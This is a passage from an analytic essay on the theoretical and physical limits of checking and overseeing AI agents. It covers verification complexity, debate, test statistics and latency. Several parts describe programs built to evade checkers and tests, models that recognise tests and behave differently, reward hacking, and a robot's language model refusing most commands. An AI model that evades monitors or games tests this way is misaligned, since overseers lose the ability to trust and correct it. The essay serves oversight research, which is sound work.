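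### Conservative checkers at work

A gatekeeper can also refuse programs it cannot show to be safe. Pérez-Acle separates the programs a gatekeeper must admit from those it may admit. A checkable list is enough if it contains every program the gatekeeper must admit and no forbidden one. The list may include or omit any other safe program. If the firm requires the gatekeeper to admit every safe program, the list must contain exactly the safe programs, and the halting problem rules this out. But if the firm only needs the agent to produce, say, database reports built from an approved template, a gatekeeper that recognises the template can admit all of them and nothing dangerous.

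eBPF programs run inside the core of the Linux operating system, where one bad memory access could crash the machine. In rough outline, the eBPF verifier checks each program before it is loaded by tracing the paths it could take and tracking the values each variable might hold. It rejects the program unless it can establish that every memory access stays within bounds and that the program finishes. For example, it rejects a program that reads a byte from a network packet at a position specified by the packet itself, but it can accept the program if the programmer adds a test that the position lies inside the packet. Sometimes the programmer has to rewrite a program that was already safe, because the position was always going to be inside the packet for a reason the programmer knew but the verifier could not establish.

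With proof-carrying code, whoever supplies a program has to attach a formal proof that it obeys the rule, and the recipient only has to run a proof checker. For the payment software, the firm could require the coding agent to submit each change with a proof that the updated software never connects to an outside server. It wouldn't matter how the agent found the proof or whether anyone trusts the agent, because a wrong proof fails the check. The firm would also have to reject safe programs that nobody can prove safe.

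Every such scheme leaves out infinitely many safe programs, and Pérez-Acle shows how to write one down. The program searches for a certificate by which the gatekeeper would approve it, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A gatekeeper that never approves an unsafe program can never approve this one, so the search never succeeds and the program never performs the operation. He built such programs for four simple safety checkers, and none performed the forbidden operation in 100,000 steps. Rejecting these programs matters little, since they do nothing useful. The gatekeeper would also have to refuse a useful program with the same search attached, but the supplier can leave the search out. The theorem doesn't show how many useful programs a real checker would reject, because that depends on the checker.

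### Random programs and hostile ones

Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, each 4 to 24 instructions long, and short trial runs caught nearly all the unsafe ones. Runs of 64 steps missed only two.

Longer programs need longer tests. For programs of 4 instructions, 8 steps were enough to catch every unsafe one. At every length, half of the unsafe programs could be detected within about six steps, but the number of steps needed to detect 99% of them rose from 3 for the shortest programs to 21 for the longest. Any test of fixed length will therefore start to miss unsafe programs as programs get longer, even if nobody is trying to evade it.

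Running the confidentiality test for longer did not remove all its errors. From 64 steps up to 4,096, it still rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length. Every compliant program it rejected at 4,096 steps published the same endless sequence in both runs, but at different speeds. Wherever the test stopped, one run's record was longer than the other's, and the test counted the difference as a leak.

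Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. These programs can be simple. One of his templates counts down from a chosen number d and performs the forbidden operation at step 2d + 3. If d is 1,000, that is step 2,003, so the program passes a 1,000-step test. The firm could catch this program by reading its code, where the countdown is obvious. Programs that run the checker on themselves and do the opposite of what it predicts are harder to deal with, because they defeat every checker that answers early.

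It is uncertain where a real AI agent's code falls between these extremes. The code is not random, and most of it is probably not hostile, but Pérez-Acle warns that a different mix of programs would give different error rates.

### The fifth busy beaver

Alfonseca and colleagues use the busy beaver problem, introduced by the mathematician Tibor Radó in 1962, to illustrate how hard containment would be. Among all Turing machines with n states and two symbols that eventually stop when started on a blank tape, the busy beaver is the one that leaves the most marks on the tape. A closely related number, S(n), is the largest number of steps that any of these machines takes before stopping. No algorithm computes S(n) for every n. If one did, we could decide whether any given n-state machine stops on a blank tape by running it for S(n) steps and checking whether it had stopped.

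In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues wrote that the busy beavers were known only for machines with fewer than five states. The best five-state machine anyone had found stopped after 47,176,870 steps and left 4,098 marks. About 40 others seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved that they did. A superintelligent machine would have far more states, they argued, and checking it for harm should be even harder.

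*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) has since settled the five-state case, proving that S(5) is 47,176,870 and that the maximum number of marks is 4,098. There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines, but only 181,385,789 remain after leaving out those that differ only in the names of their states or in instructions they never reach. The team ran each remaining machine through a series of programs called deciders, which return "halts", "doesn't halt" or "unknown". Each decider is a conservative checker that covers some families of machines and passes over the rest. No decider could resolve the last thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, so nobody could have discovered the pattern by watching the machine run.

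The whole proof is written in Coq, a program that mechanically checks every step of a mathematical proof. The check takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. To verify the result, a reader who trusts Coq needs to read only a 121-line file containing the theorem and its definitions. Earlier work was harder to trust. Allen Brady's 1983 proof for four states relied partly on Brady looking through printouts until he was satisfied that the remaining machines would never stop.

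None of this contradicts the theorem. For any fixed n there are finitely many machines, so S(n) is a number and some finite table correctly lists which machines stop. The theorem rules out a single method that produces the right table for every n. The deciders and thirteen special proofs that settled the five-state machines are not enough for six states. About 1,214 of the roughly 33 billion six-state machines remain open. One of these, Antihydra, runs forever only if a conjecture about repeatedly multiplying by three halves and rounding down is true, and that conjecture resembles a notoriously hard open problem. One can build a 25-state machine that stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and a 748-state machine whose behaviour the standard axioms of set theory cannot settle, assuming those axioms are consistent. As Alfonseca and colleagues wrote in 2021, any particular n may be decidable,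 but the algorithm has to grow more complex without limit as n increases.

The comparison with superintelligence is weaker. The number of states indicates how hard the hardest machine of that size is to analyze, but a particular machine may be much easier. For example, a program with a million states that prints a fixed text is easy to check. The busy beaver team had to determine whether every machine on the list halts, whereas an overseer can choose which program to run and reject any that are too hard to analyze.

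The six-state machines also count against CSER's suggestion that a program has to be deliberately built to be unpredictable in principle. Nobody designed Antihydra, which turned up in a list of all small machines. Such cases are rare there, though, with about one machine in 27 million open.

The history also shows that a confident "never" is weak evidence without a proof. In 1963 Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present", and twenty years later Brady solved it. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state value, but in the spring of 2024 a contributor known only as mxdys released the complete proof. Blanchard and colleagues, explicitly following this tradition, now predict that nobody will ever prove the six-state value.

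## Checks that could be done in theory but are too large to finish

A computer with a fixed amount of memory and no further input must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, so the halting theorem does not apply to it. Whether its program will ever leak a password is therefore decidable in theory, by running the program until it stops or repeats. But even with 200 bits of memory, that could take far longer than the age of the universe. A laptop with 16 gigabytes has about 2^(1.4 × 10^11) possible states, a number with about 41 billion digits.

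### What a time limit buys

Suppose the firm lets each program that the coding agent writes run for at most T steps, and asks only whether the program sends customer data within those steps. Pérez-Acle's time-budget theorem shows that no always-correct checker can be faster than a full sandbox run by more than a constant factor on every program. The proof uses a close relative of Contrary, the program that defeats every halting checker.

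Take any checker D that always finishes and is supposed to be right about every program and every time limit. Pérez-Acle constructs a program d_T that contains D, the number T and a copy of its own code, and that does the following:

1. It runs D, without any visible action, to find out whether d_T will send the data within T steps.
2. If D answers "no", d_T sends the data.
3. If D answers "yes", d_T does nothing.

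If D answers early enough for d_T to act on the answer within the time limit, D is wrong whichever answer it gives. D can be right about d_T only by taking longer than that.

The constant factor arises because D runs more slowly inside another program. If each step of D takes c steps when d_T simulates it, then D's running time t must satisfy c × t ≥ T, apart from small corrections. With a limit of one hour and a tenfold slowdown, an always-correct checker needs at least about six minutes on this program. In one of Pérez-Acle's simulations, the checker ran each program for half the limit. With a limit of 1,024 steps, it used 513, and the program written against it broke the rule at step 515.

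The program d_T is short because T appears in it only as a written number. Raising the limit from a million steps to a billion adds about ten binary digits to the code but multiplies the checker's work by a thousand, so the work grows exponentially with the length of the program. The theorem also covers programs with m bits of memory. If such a program hasn't done something within 2^m steps, it never will, so the theorem applies with T set to 2^m, and an always-correct checker can need on the order of 2^m steps.

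Pérez-Acle also proves that the checker needs more than m − c bits of memory, where c is a constant. If it needed fewer, a program with m bits could run the checker on itself and do the opposite. This partly supports the intuition that a small overseer cannot verify a large system, but the proof covers only overseers that always answer and are never wrong. A checker that may answer "don't know" can be small and fast.

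The agent can often save the checker this work by attaching a short proof to each program. But nobody knows whether every verdict under a time limit has a short proof that can be checked quickly. If every verdict did, every problem that a machine can solve in exponential time would be in NP, which has been neither proved nor disproved.

### Counting the cases in a neural network

The network inside the coding agent is a program too, and a single pass through it takes a fixed number of steps. Many neural networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which add up their weighted inputs and output the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A typical verification question is whether the network's output stays below some threshold for every input in a given range.

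Each ReLU is either on, passing its sum through, or off, giving zero. Once we fix which units are on, the network becomes a linear formula, and standard methods can quickly find the largest output that formula allows. But n units can have up to 2^n on-off patterns. For 20 units that is up to 1,048,576 patterns, and at a millisecond each, checking them all would take about 17 minutes, compared with about 35 years for 40 units.

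Some patterns never occur. If the network has two inputs and ten units in its first layer, each unit switches on or off along a straight line in the plane of possible inputs. Ten lines divide a plane into at most 56 pieces, so at most 56 of the layer's 1,024 patterns are possible. But with more inputs and more layers, the number of possible patterns can grow very quickly.

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, a result Großmann (2026) recalls in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. NP-complete means that the problem is in NP and that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. If the property is that a network's output never exceeds a threshold, the problem is in NP because an input that breaks the threshold is a short certificate of the failure. It is as hard as any other problem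 in NP because ReLUs can compute logical operations. For example, if x, y and z are each 0 or 1, then 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y − z) equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Pieces like this can form a network whose output exceeds the threshold only if its inputs describe a schedule that satisfies a long list of rules. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also solve such scheduling problems quickly.

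Katz and colleagues nevertheless verified several properties of networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs and therefore about 2 × 10^90 on-off patterns, too many for the solver to have gone through one by one.

Many later solvers use branch and bound. The solver first computes a crude upper limit on the output, treating each unit as if it could take its worst value independently of the others. If that limit is below the threshold, the solver has proved the property without examining any on/off pattern. Otherwise it picks a unit, treats "on" and "off" as separate cases, and computes a tighter limit for each.

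For example, suppose we want to show that a network's output never exceeds 1.5. The network has one input x, between −1 and 1, and its output is the sum of two units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Each unit can reach 1, so bounding them separately only shows that the output is at most 2. But when x ≥ 0, the second unit outputs 0, so the sum is at most 1. When x ≤ 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the same limit holds. Two cases are therefore enough, although the two units have four conceivable on/off patterns. In larger networks, a single bound near the top of the search can settle millions of patterns at once. Units that stay on or stay off over the whole input range don't need to be split into cases.

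On some networks, the bounds stay loose and the solver has to split almost every unit, as we should expect from an NP-complete problem. A solver that stops early and reports "unknown" is a conservative checker.

The practical size limit has risen. In 2020, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* described networks with millions or billions of parameters (the numbers set during training) as generally too large for formal verification. By 2022, the annual competition for these solvers included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. The questions about VGG-16 involved small changes to particular images, which leave most units little room to switch. A proof that slightly altering one photograph does not change its label is useful, but it covers no other photograph. A small language model such as Llama-3.2-3B has more than twenty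 times as many parameters as VGG-16, and the property the firm cares about, that no prompt makes the agent leak a password, covers a much larger set of inputs.

### Transformers that accept only enormous texts

Most language models are transformers, networks that process each position in a text using information from other positions. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, studied a simplified kind in which each position uses information from exactly one other position, the best match. They asked whether a given transformer accepts at least one text. If "accept" means "give a forbidden answer", this amounts to asking whether the model is ever unsafe.

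They prove that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a machine can solve with memory exponential in the size of the input, here the transformer. They prove the same for deciding whether two transformers accept the same texts. A firm would have to answer that question to be certain that a compressed copy of its model behaves exactly like the original.

A small transformer can recognise very long and highly structured texts. For example, one transformer accepts a text only if it consists of sixteen symbols numbered 0000 to 1111, each compatible with its neighbour. With numbers of N binary digits, a transformer of modest size can check 2^N such symbols. It can also check a record of a computation that uses about 2^N memory cells, by comparing each cell with the cell of the same number one step earlier. Such a computation may run for around 2^(2^N) steps,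 and the shortest text that the transformer accepts has to record all of them. Ignoring constants, N = 10 gives a text of about 10^308 symbols. A tester who tried only shorter texts would never see the transformer accept anything.

The proof holds for the limited numerical precision of real computers, but it allows text of any length, while a deployed model has a limit. If the model reads at most a million word fragments, a forbidden answer that needs 10^308 symbols to trigger it can't be triggered. Any triggering text within the limit is short enough to serve as a certificate, so the problem is back in NP. It is still hard in the worst case, but only as hard as the problem for ReLU networks, which is far easier than the one in the theorem.

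### Letting two AI systems argue

The checker works alone in all of these problems, but an overseer who can question other systems may be able to check far more. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a much weaker judge decides who won.

Suppose the payment software has a log of 2^40 entries, about a trillion, and one system claims that exactly 12 of them are unauthorised transfers. The judge cannot count them. The claimant gives separate counts for the two halves of the log, which must add up to 12, and the opponent, which disputes the claim, picks the half whose count it says is wrong. They repeat this with the chosen half, and after 40 rounds a single entry is left, which the judge reads. If the true number is 13, at least one half has a wrong count in every round, whatever the claimant says, and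 an honest opponent can always pick it. If the true number is 12, an honest claimant gives correct counts throughout, and the last entry matches the claimant's count for it.

A judge limited to polynomial time, the limit that defines the class P, can confirm "yes" answers to problems in NP if one AI system supplies the certificates. Nayebi (2025) notes in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* that debate with optimal play reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. A typical PSPACE problem is to determine who wins a game of limited length, which requires knowing whether some opening move leaves a good answer to every reply, and to every reply after that. Debaters explore only one sequence of moves, which is enough to settle the answer if both play perfectly.

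"Optimal play" is a very strong assumption. The honest opponent in the example can pick the wrong half only because it has counted the log itself. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described what happens when the honest debater can't locate the error, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater presents an argument of, say, a hundred steps, built so that one step is false but neither debater can tell which. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is wrong, but the rules require it to point to the faulty step, and a guess would be right one time in a hundred. The judge can't distinguish this argument from a good one in which the critic has found no flaw.

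Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras have proposed protocols that require less of the honest debater. In one from 2023, an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps to win, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. The protocol works for a narrower class of problems, roughly those that an efficient procedure could solve if it could consult human judgement.

Their 2025 protocol, prover-estimator debate, is designed to counter obfuscation. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, estimates the probability of each. The prover must then find a smaller claim whose estimated probability is wrong. It cannot do this if it has hidden a flaw that even it cannot find. In the hundred-step argument, the estimator could give each step a probability of 99%. If the steps are independent, the whole argument has a probability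 of only 37%, so the judge has reason to doubt it even though nobody has found the false step.

The guarantee rests on a stability assumption: roughly, that small errors in the estimates do not change the conclusion. The protocol needs this assumption because, in the same example, an estimate of 99.9% for each step would have put the argument as a whole at 90%. Few people could justify choosing between estimates that differ by less than one percentage point per step, so the assumption may be quite demanding for long chains of reasoning in which every step must hold. The guarantee also assumes a competent judge. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, points out that debate relies on exact verification by a correct and unbiased human judge, and how well people do in that role is a question for experiments.

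### How much communication agreement takes

Debate presupposes that the judge and the debaters mean the same thing by "unauthorised". Nayebi studies how much people and AI systems must tell each other to agree on such matters. Nayebi's model has N participants and M objectives. Each objective scores every possible situation between 0 and 1, for example on how well a code change protects privacy. The participants start with different beliefs and information, and exchange messages. They count as agreeing once any two participants' expected scores on any objective differ by at most ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ.

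Nayebi deliberately makes generous assumptions, namely that the participants are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power, communicate without noise and face no adversary. Even so, for some objectives and starting beliefs, every method of communication needs a number of bits at least proportional to M × N² × log(1/ε). More computing power cannot reduce this number, because each participant lacks information that only the others have.

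The 2025 version of the work gives a figure of log₂((1 − δ)/(2ε)) bits for each pair of participants and each objective. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 5.6 bits, or six yes-or-no answers. This is close to the log₂ 50 bits needed to pick out one of the 50 intervals of width 0.02 between 0 and 1. Ten participants form 45 pairs, so with five objectives the total is about 1,250 bits, roughly as much data as a long sentence of text.

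The general bound is no obstacle when the list of objectives is short. It matters when the list is very long, and Nayebi's conclusion that encoding "all human values" is intractable applies when the number of objectives approaches the number of possible situations. The factor N² also shrinks if only some pairs have to agree. For example, a firm may need each of its AI agents to agree with the head of security, but not with one another.

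A stronger bound applies when participants change their minds gradually, so that each bit of a message shifts the odds by at most a fixed factor, and settle on common starting beliefs before they discuss the objective. They need at least on the order of D × ν bits for each objective and each pair of participants, where D is the number of possible situations and ν measures how far apart their beliefs were at the start. If 30 yes-or-no features describe a situation, D is about a billion. With ν = 0.1 and constants left out, the bound is about 100 million bits, which two computers can exchange in seconds. A person conveying 100 bits a second without sleeping would need 12 days, or 35 years if there were 40 features.

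Nayebi calculates that two participants with limited computing power might need up to about 10^(10^13.28) elementary operations, even with a single objective and very loose tolerances. That is far more than the number of atoms in the universe. But the figure is an upper bound on the time one particular method takes, so it doesn't rule out a much faster method.

Nayebi proves a lower bound for methods in which the participants learn about each other only by drawing samples. If their beliefs differ by a small amount ν, they may need at least about 1/ν samples before they can begin. In Nayebi's construction, ν is about e^(−D), where D is the number of possible situations, so even 50 situations require roughly 5 × 10^21 samples. He concludes that in large state spaces reward hacking, where a system scores well on its stated objective without doing what people wanted, is "globally inevitable".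 "Inevitable" seems too strong for a bound that rests on one carefully chosen pair of beliefs and on participants who may only sample. A head of security, for example, can tell an agent in one sentence never to send customer data to an outside server, and neither of them has to come across a rare example first. Nayebi's practical advice, which is compatible with this, is to keep lists of objectives short and concentrate oversight on the most safety-critical situations, because covering all situations evenly would take too much work.

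### How far testing can go

Ordinary testing can also become too large to finish when failures are rare. If the agent fails on a fraction p of tasks, the chance that it passes all n independent tests is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n tests without a failure, the firm can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

To show in this way that the rate is below one in a billion, the firm needs three billion tests without a failure. At one test a minute, that takes 5,700 years, or about seven months with 10,000 copies of the agent running in parallel. At ten cents a test, the total cost is $300 million. This is a practical limit, and some AI developers could afford the tests. If one test fails, the firm needs about 4.7 billion tests with no further failure to reach the same conclusion. If it repairs the fault instead, it has a new system, and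 strictly speaking the count starts again.

Testing for very rare failures becomes impractical when each test must last for hours of real operation. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about software that keeps aircraft in the air, where the target is around one failure in a billion hours. Checking that target takes about three billion hours of testing, or 342,000 years. They also examined a shortcut that works only if separately built systems fail independently. Suppose a firm has two monitors written by separate teams, and tests show that each misses at most one dangerous action in 32,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same action only about once in a billion times, and the firm has needed fewer than 100,000 tests for each. But hard cases tend to be hard for both monitors. To show that the errors are independent, the firm would have to measure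 how often the monitors fail together, which again takes billions of tests.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a current AI model. Six outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. The argument depends heavily on the model's failures at test tasks that require stealth or awareness of its own situation. According to the review, systems that could cause severe harm typically need failure probabilities near one in a billion, and no known method can demonstrate this by black-box testing alone. The reviewers also point out that developers want some of the missing abilities, such as situational awareness, because they make products more useful. The evidence may therefore not apply to the next version of the model.

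Knowing where failures can occur greatly reduces the number of tests needed. Suppose the agent can do serious damage only when a task touches the passwords, which happens in one task in a million. If the agent fails on fewer than one in a thousand of those tasks, its overall rate of serious failures is below one in a billion. It takes 3,000 tests of those tasks to show that the agent meets the one-in-a-thousand limit. But the firm has to know in some other way that the rest of the tasks are harmless, for example by restricting the agent's access to passwords.

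All of these calculations assume that the test tasks resemble the tasks in real use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) analyses what happens if the model's behaviour depends on a feature that is rare in the tests and common afterwards. Suppose the feature appears in one test task in ten million but in 5% of real tasks, and the agent fails whenever it appears. The chance that the feature turns up in 10,000 tests is about 0.1%, so the firm will almost certainly see a perfect record and conclude that the failure rate is below 0.03%, when it is really 5%. This can happen even if the agent isn't hiding anything, as in one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car that nobody tested enough in snow.

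A system that can recognise tests may produce the same pattern systematically, because being under test is itself a feature that disappears in real use. The outside testing company that sees only the agent's answers faces this problem, which Santos-Grueiro calls normative indistinguishability. A longer record of the same sort doesn't help, because the 3/n rule still holds but only for the failure rate under test. A failed test is still informative.

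Other work reports that outside checks miss some flaws. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* describes language models that pass standard black-box tests but become severely misaligned after one harmless update. Großmann cites proofs that no efficient filter can catch every harmful prompt.

### Which of these results are unconditional

Claims that a check is intractable often leave out the proof's assumptions. Some results hold only for the hardest cases, and some depend on conjectures.

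| Result | Cases it covers | What remains unproved | What runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| An always-correct check takes about as long as the time limit | Programs written to defeat the checker | Nothing | Running time |
| Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete | The hardest networks of each size | That P and NP differ | Running time |
| Verifying simplified transformers is EXPSPACE-complete | The hardest transformers, with texts of any length | Nothing, for "no polynomial-time method"; a standard conjecture, for doubly exponential time | Time and memory |
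| Agreement needs a minimum number of bits | Objectives and beliefs chosen to be hard | Nothing | Communication |
| Debate reaches PSPACE | Every problem in the class, with perfect debaters | That PSPACE is larger than P or NP | The debaters' computing power |
| n passed tests bound the failure rate at 3/n | Any system, if nothing but its test record is known | That tests resemble real use | Number of tests |

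If P equaled NP, a polynomial-time method could verify ReLU networks. The result on transformers would still hold, because theorists have proved that exponential memory solves problems that polynomial memory cannot. The case for debate also rests partly on a conjecture, that PSPACE is larger than P. Nobody has proved this, so the judge could conceivably answer the same questions without the debaters, though very few theorists believe so.

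The bound for testing is the only one in the table that does not depend on a hard case. If the firm can only run tests, it needs just as many to judge a perfectly safe agent as a dangerous one. The other bounds are worst-case results, and the agent's actual network may be much easier to verify than the hardest network of its size. These theorems rule out a general procedure that is fast on everything. Großmann, who uses them to argue that alignment is not solvable, acknowledges that they don't imply that every restricted system or every property is hard to verify.

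These results show how much computation a check would take, not that it is impossible in principle. To conclude that a check "cannot" be done, one must compare that amount with the computation available. A machine that does a billion billion steps a second does about 2^85 steps in a year. A thousand such machines do about 2^95, because each doubling of speed adds only one to the exponent. An exponential check therefore goes from easy to infeasible over a fairly narrow range of sizes, and physics eventually limits how far faster machines can push that range. Checking every pattern in the 40-unit network would take 35 years on one ordinary computer but only 13 days on a thousand. For the 300-unit aircraft networks, no number of computers would be enough, and Katz and colleagues could verify them only because their solver could skip almost every pattern.

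## Speed, delay and energy: physical limits on oversight

Even a check that needs little computation can finish too late to prevent harm. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that fast machines would make this a general problem. He granted that people may be able to understand every machine they build "sooner or later", but said that this may take longer than the machine needs to finish its task, so that any criticism comes too late to matter. He compared this to a car that may hit a wall before the driver can react and stop it.

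An operator needs timely information as well as the power to intervene. Wiener compares this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but the brain receives no signal of their position, so the patient cannot stand up. Similarly, an operator with a working off switch may learn too late when to use it.

Even a slow machine can cause harm before its overseer knows to stop it. In another of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory runs at maximum output while unsold bottles slowly pile up. The owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that nobody wants the bottles and he should have stopped production.

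### The timing inequality

We can write Wiener's argument as an inequality. An intervention prevents the harm only if

t_detect + t_decide + t_signal < t_harm

The right-hand side is the time from the first visible sign of trouble until nobody can undo the damage. The left-hand side contains the time the overseer takes to notice the sign, the time to choose a response, and the time signals spend travelling. The signal term covers both directions, because news of the event has to reach the overseer and the stop command has to get back to the system. It should also include the time the system takes to halt.

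If the damage comes without any earlier sign, t_harm is zero and no overseer is fast enough, so somebody has to check the action before it happens. Otherwise, the firm can make the left-hand side smaller, for example with a faster overseer, or make the right-hand side larger by delaying the action.

### How fast people react and read

A person takes about a quarter of a second to react when waiting for one known signal with one prepared response, such as pressing a button. Choosing between responses takes longer. In 1952 the psychologist William Hick found that reaction time grows with the logarithm of the number of choices, as *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* recounts. Each doubling of the options adds about the same delay.

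Surprise also slows people down. In the experiments in *Human information processing in complex networks* (2019), people responded to sequences of stimuli, and each extra bit of surprise added 32 milliseconds to their reaction time. An event that happens once in a thousand times carries about 10 bits of surprise, so if the same rate held for a rare alarm, an operator would take about a third of a second longer to respond to it than to a routine signal.

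These figures cover simple responses. An overseer usually has to take in some information first, and people do this slowly. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour has an information rate of about 10 bits per second. For example, an expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second, and English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. The paper's estimates for other activities range from about 5 bits per second for choice-reaction experiments and memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, with reading at 28 to 45. At 5 bits per second, choosing among eight equally likely responses takes about 0.6 seconds.

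The estimate is controversial. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they say carries most of a person's information. Sauerbrei told Zimmer (2024) that including the signals people use to stand and walk would give a "vastly higher bit rate". But he called the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight", and oversight is mostly a conscious task. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) gives an even lower estimate, 3 to 4 bits per second, for the processes that select what a person attends to.

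According to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), the number measures how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person can remove per second, so it excludes anything that does not affect the outcome. Existing estimates also come from people using their own bodies and fixed interfaces. The exact value is therefore uncertain, but it would have to be wrong by a large factor to change the comparison with a fast machine.

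Suppose the coding agent acts every 50 milliseconds and writes a log line of 100 characters each time. That is 2,000 characters a second, or about 2,000 bits if the log is as predictable as English. A person who reads at 45 bits per second takes in about one line in 44. The firm could have 45 people read the log in turns, if it could pay them and they could keep up the pace. But no single reader would see the whole log, and the group would react no faster than one person. Reaction time is a physical limit for human overseers. Reading rate limits each person too, but it becomes a practical limit once several people can share the work.

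### Distance

Light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second in empty space and about 200,000 in glass fibre. London and New York are 5,600 kilometres apart, so a signal needs at least 37 milliseconds for the round trip, or 56 milliseconds over a perfectly straight fibre. If an AI agent in New York acts every 50 milliseconds, a monitor in London connected over fibre can't respond to one action in time to stop the next, even if it decides instantly.

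This limit applies to any overseer, however intelligent, but only at that distance. A monitor 100 metres from the machine has a round trip of about one microsecond in fibre. The firm can usually move the monitor, so distance rarely settles a claim about AI oversight. An exception is a robot on Mars, which is between 3 and 22 light-minutes away, so an operator on Earth who sees it rolling towards a cliff is seeing what happened minutes ago.

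### A robot that could not wait for its language model

Replacing the person with a program does not always make oversight faster, because some programs are slower than people. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) tested language models as the decision-makers for a humanoid robot that works next to people. The models received an operator's commands and simulated sensor readings as text, along with five safety rules. One rule forbade any movement once the camera disconnected, and the robot had 500 milliseconds to comply.

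The three cloud models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had median response times between 3.7 and 5.9 seconds per command, seven to twelve times the window. A small model on a local graphics card, qwen3:8b, had a median of 1.26 seconds when it received the full conversation history. That is two and a half times the window, so Bajrami and colleagues' statement that even the fastest was an order of magnitude too slow is true only of the cloud models.

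The local model was also much less reliable. With the full history, it broke the safety rules 156 times in 500 commands, compared with four times for Claude Haiku 4.5 and never for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

These response times include several sensor queries per command and any waiting imposed by the cloud provider's usage limits, so they are not the minimum time a language model needs to respond. In an early run without caching, where the provider reprocessed the whole conversation for every command, the median was 48 seconds. This suggests that much of the delay comes from how engineers set up the system, and other hardware or a smaller task might reduce it.

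Bajrami and colleagues recommend that simple programs on the robot enforce the time-critical rules. Such a program reads the distance sensor and stops the robot whenever a person is within half a metre, without consulting the language model. Certified protective stops react within milliseconds. The language model still makes the decisions that can wait a few seconds.

The simple program is fast because its rule is crude. It can compare a distance with a threshold, but no sensor reading corresponds directly to "do not hand the tool blade-first", one of the paper's examples of a rule that needs judgement. A crude rule also stops some harmless movements. More complex systems can also be too restrictive. In simulation, a larger local model, qwen3:30b, broke no rules but refused 62% of commands outright.

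### An agent that acts every 50 milliseconds

Suppose the coding agent takes a harmful action, and the overseer sees it at once and tries to stop the agent before it acts again. How many more actions the agent takes depends on how long it takes to stop it.

| Overseer | Time until the agent stops | Further actions |
|---|---|---|
| A person waiting with a finger on the button | 0.25 s | 5 |
| A person who needs to read and think | 10 s | 200 |
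| A language model in the cloud, at GPT-4o-mini's median | 4.4 s | 88 |
| A local language model, at qwen3:8b's median | 1.26 s | 25 |
| A simple program in London, with the agent in New York | 57 ms | 1 |
| A simple program on the same machine | 1 ms | 0 |

None of these overseers prevents the original action. To prevent it, an overseer has to check it before the agent acts. If the simple program takes one millisecond to approve each action, the agent acts every 51 milliseconds instead of every 50, a slowdown of about 2%. If a person takes 30 seconds to approve each action, reviewing the 72,000 actions the agent would otherwise take in an hour takes 600 hours.

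Most actions can be undone, though, so the firm could let the agent take those freely and hold only the irreversible ones, such as sending money or customer records, for a person to review. If one action in 1,000 is irreversible, each hour of the agent's work produces 72 cases, which take a reviewer 36 minutes. An agent that waits for each answer therefore takes 96 minutes to do an hour's work, while one that can work on another task in the meantime loses less time. If one action in 100 is irreversible, the firm needs six reviewers to keep up with an agent that never waits. Holding these actions removes the physical limit, because the firm can make t_harm as long as it chooses, but a practical limit remains.

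The rule still has to recognise irreversible actions. A cautious version would hold every action except those on a list of actions the firm knows how to undo. It will hold some harmless actions, and it can still fail if many reversible steps add up to something irreversible, or if nobody notices a mistake until it is too late to undo. Somebody also has to review held actions during the delay, since holding a payment for ten minutes only postpones it if nobody looks at it.

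### Ceilings on computation

The laws of nature also limit how much computation an overseer can do with a given amount of energy. Landauer's bound is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Erasing a bit reduces its two possible states to one, which lowers its entropy, so the computer must release at least kT ln 2 of heat to its surroundings, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026) gives the bound as 2.97 × 10^-21 joules per bit at body temperature (310 kelvin).

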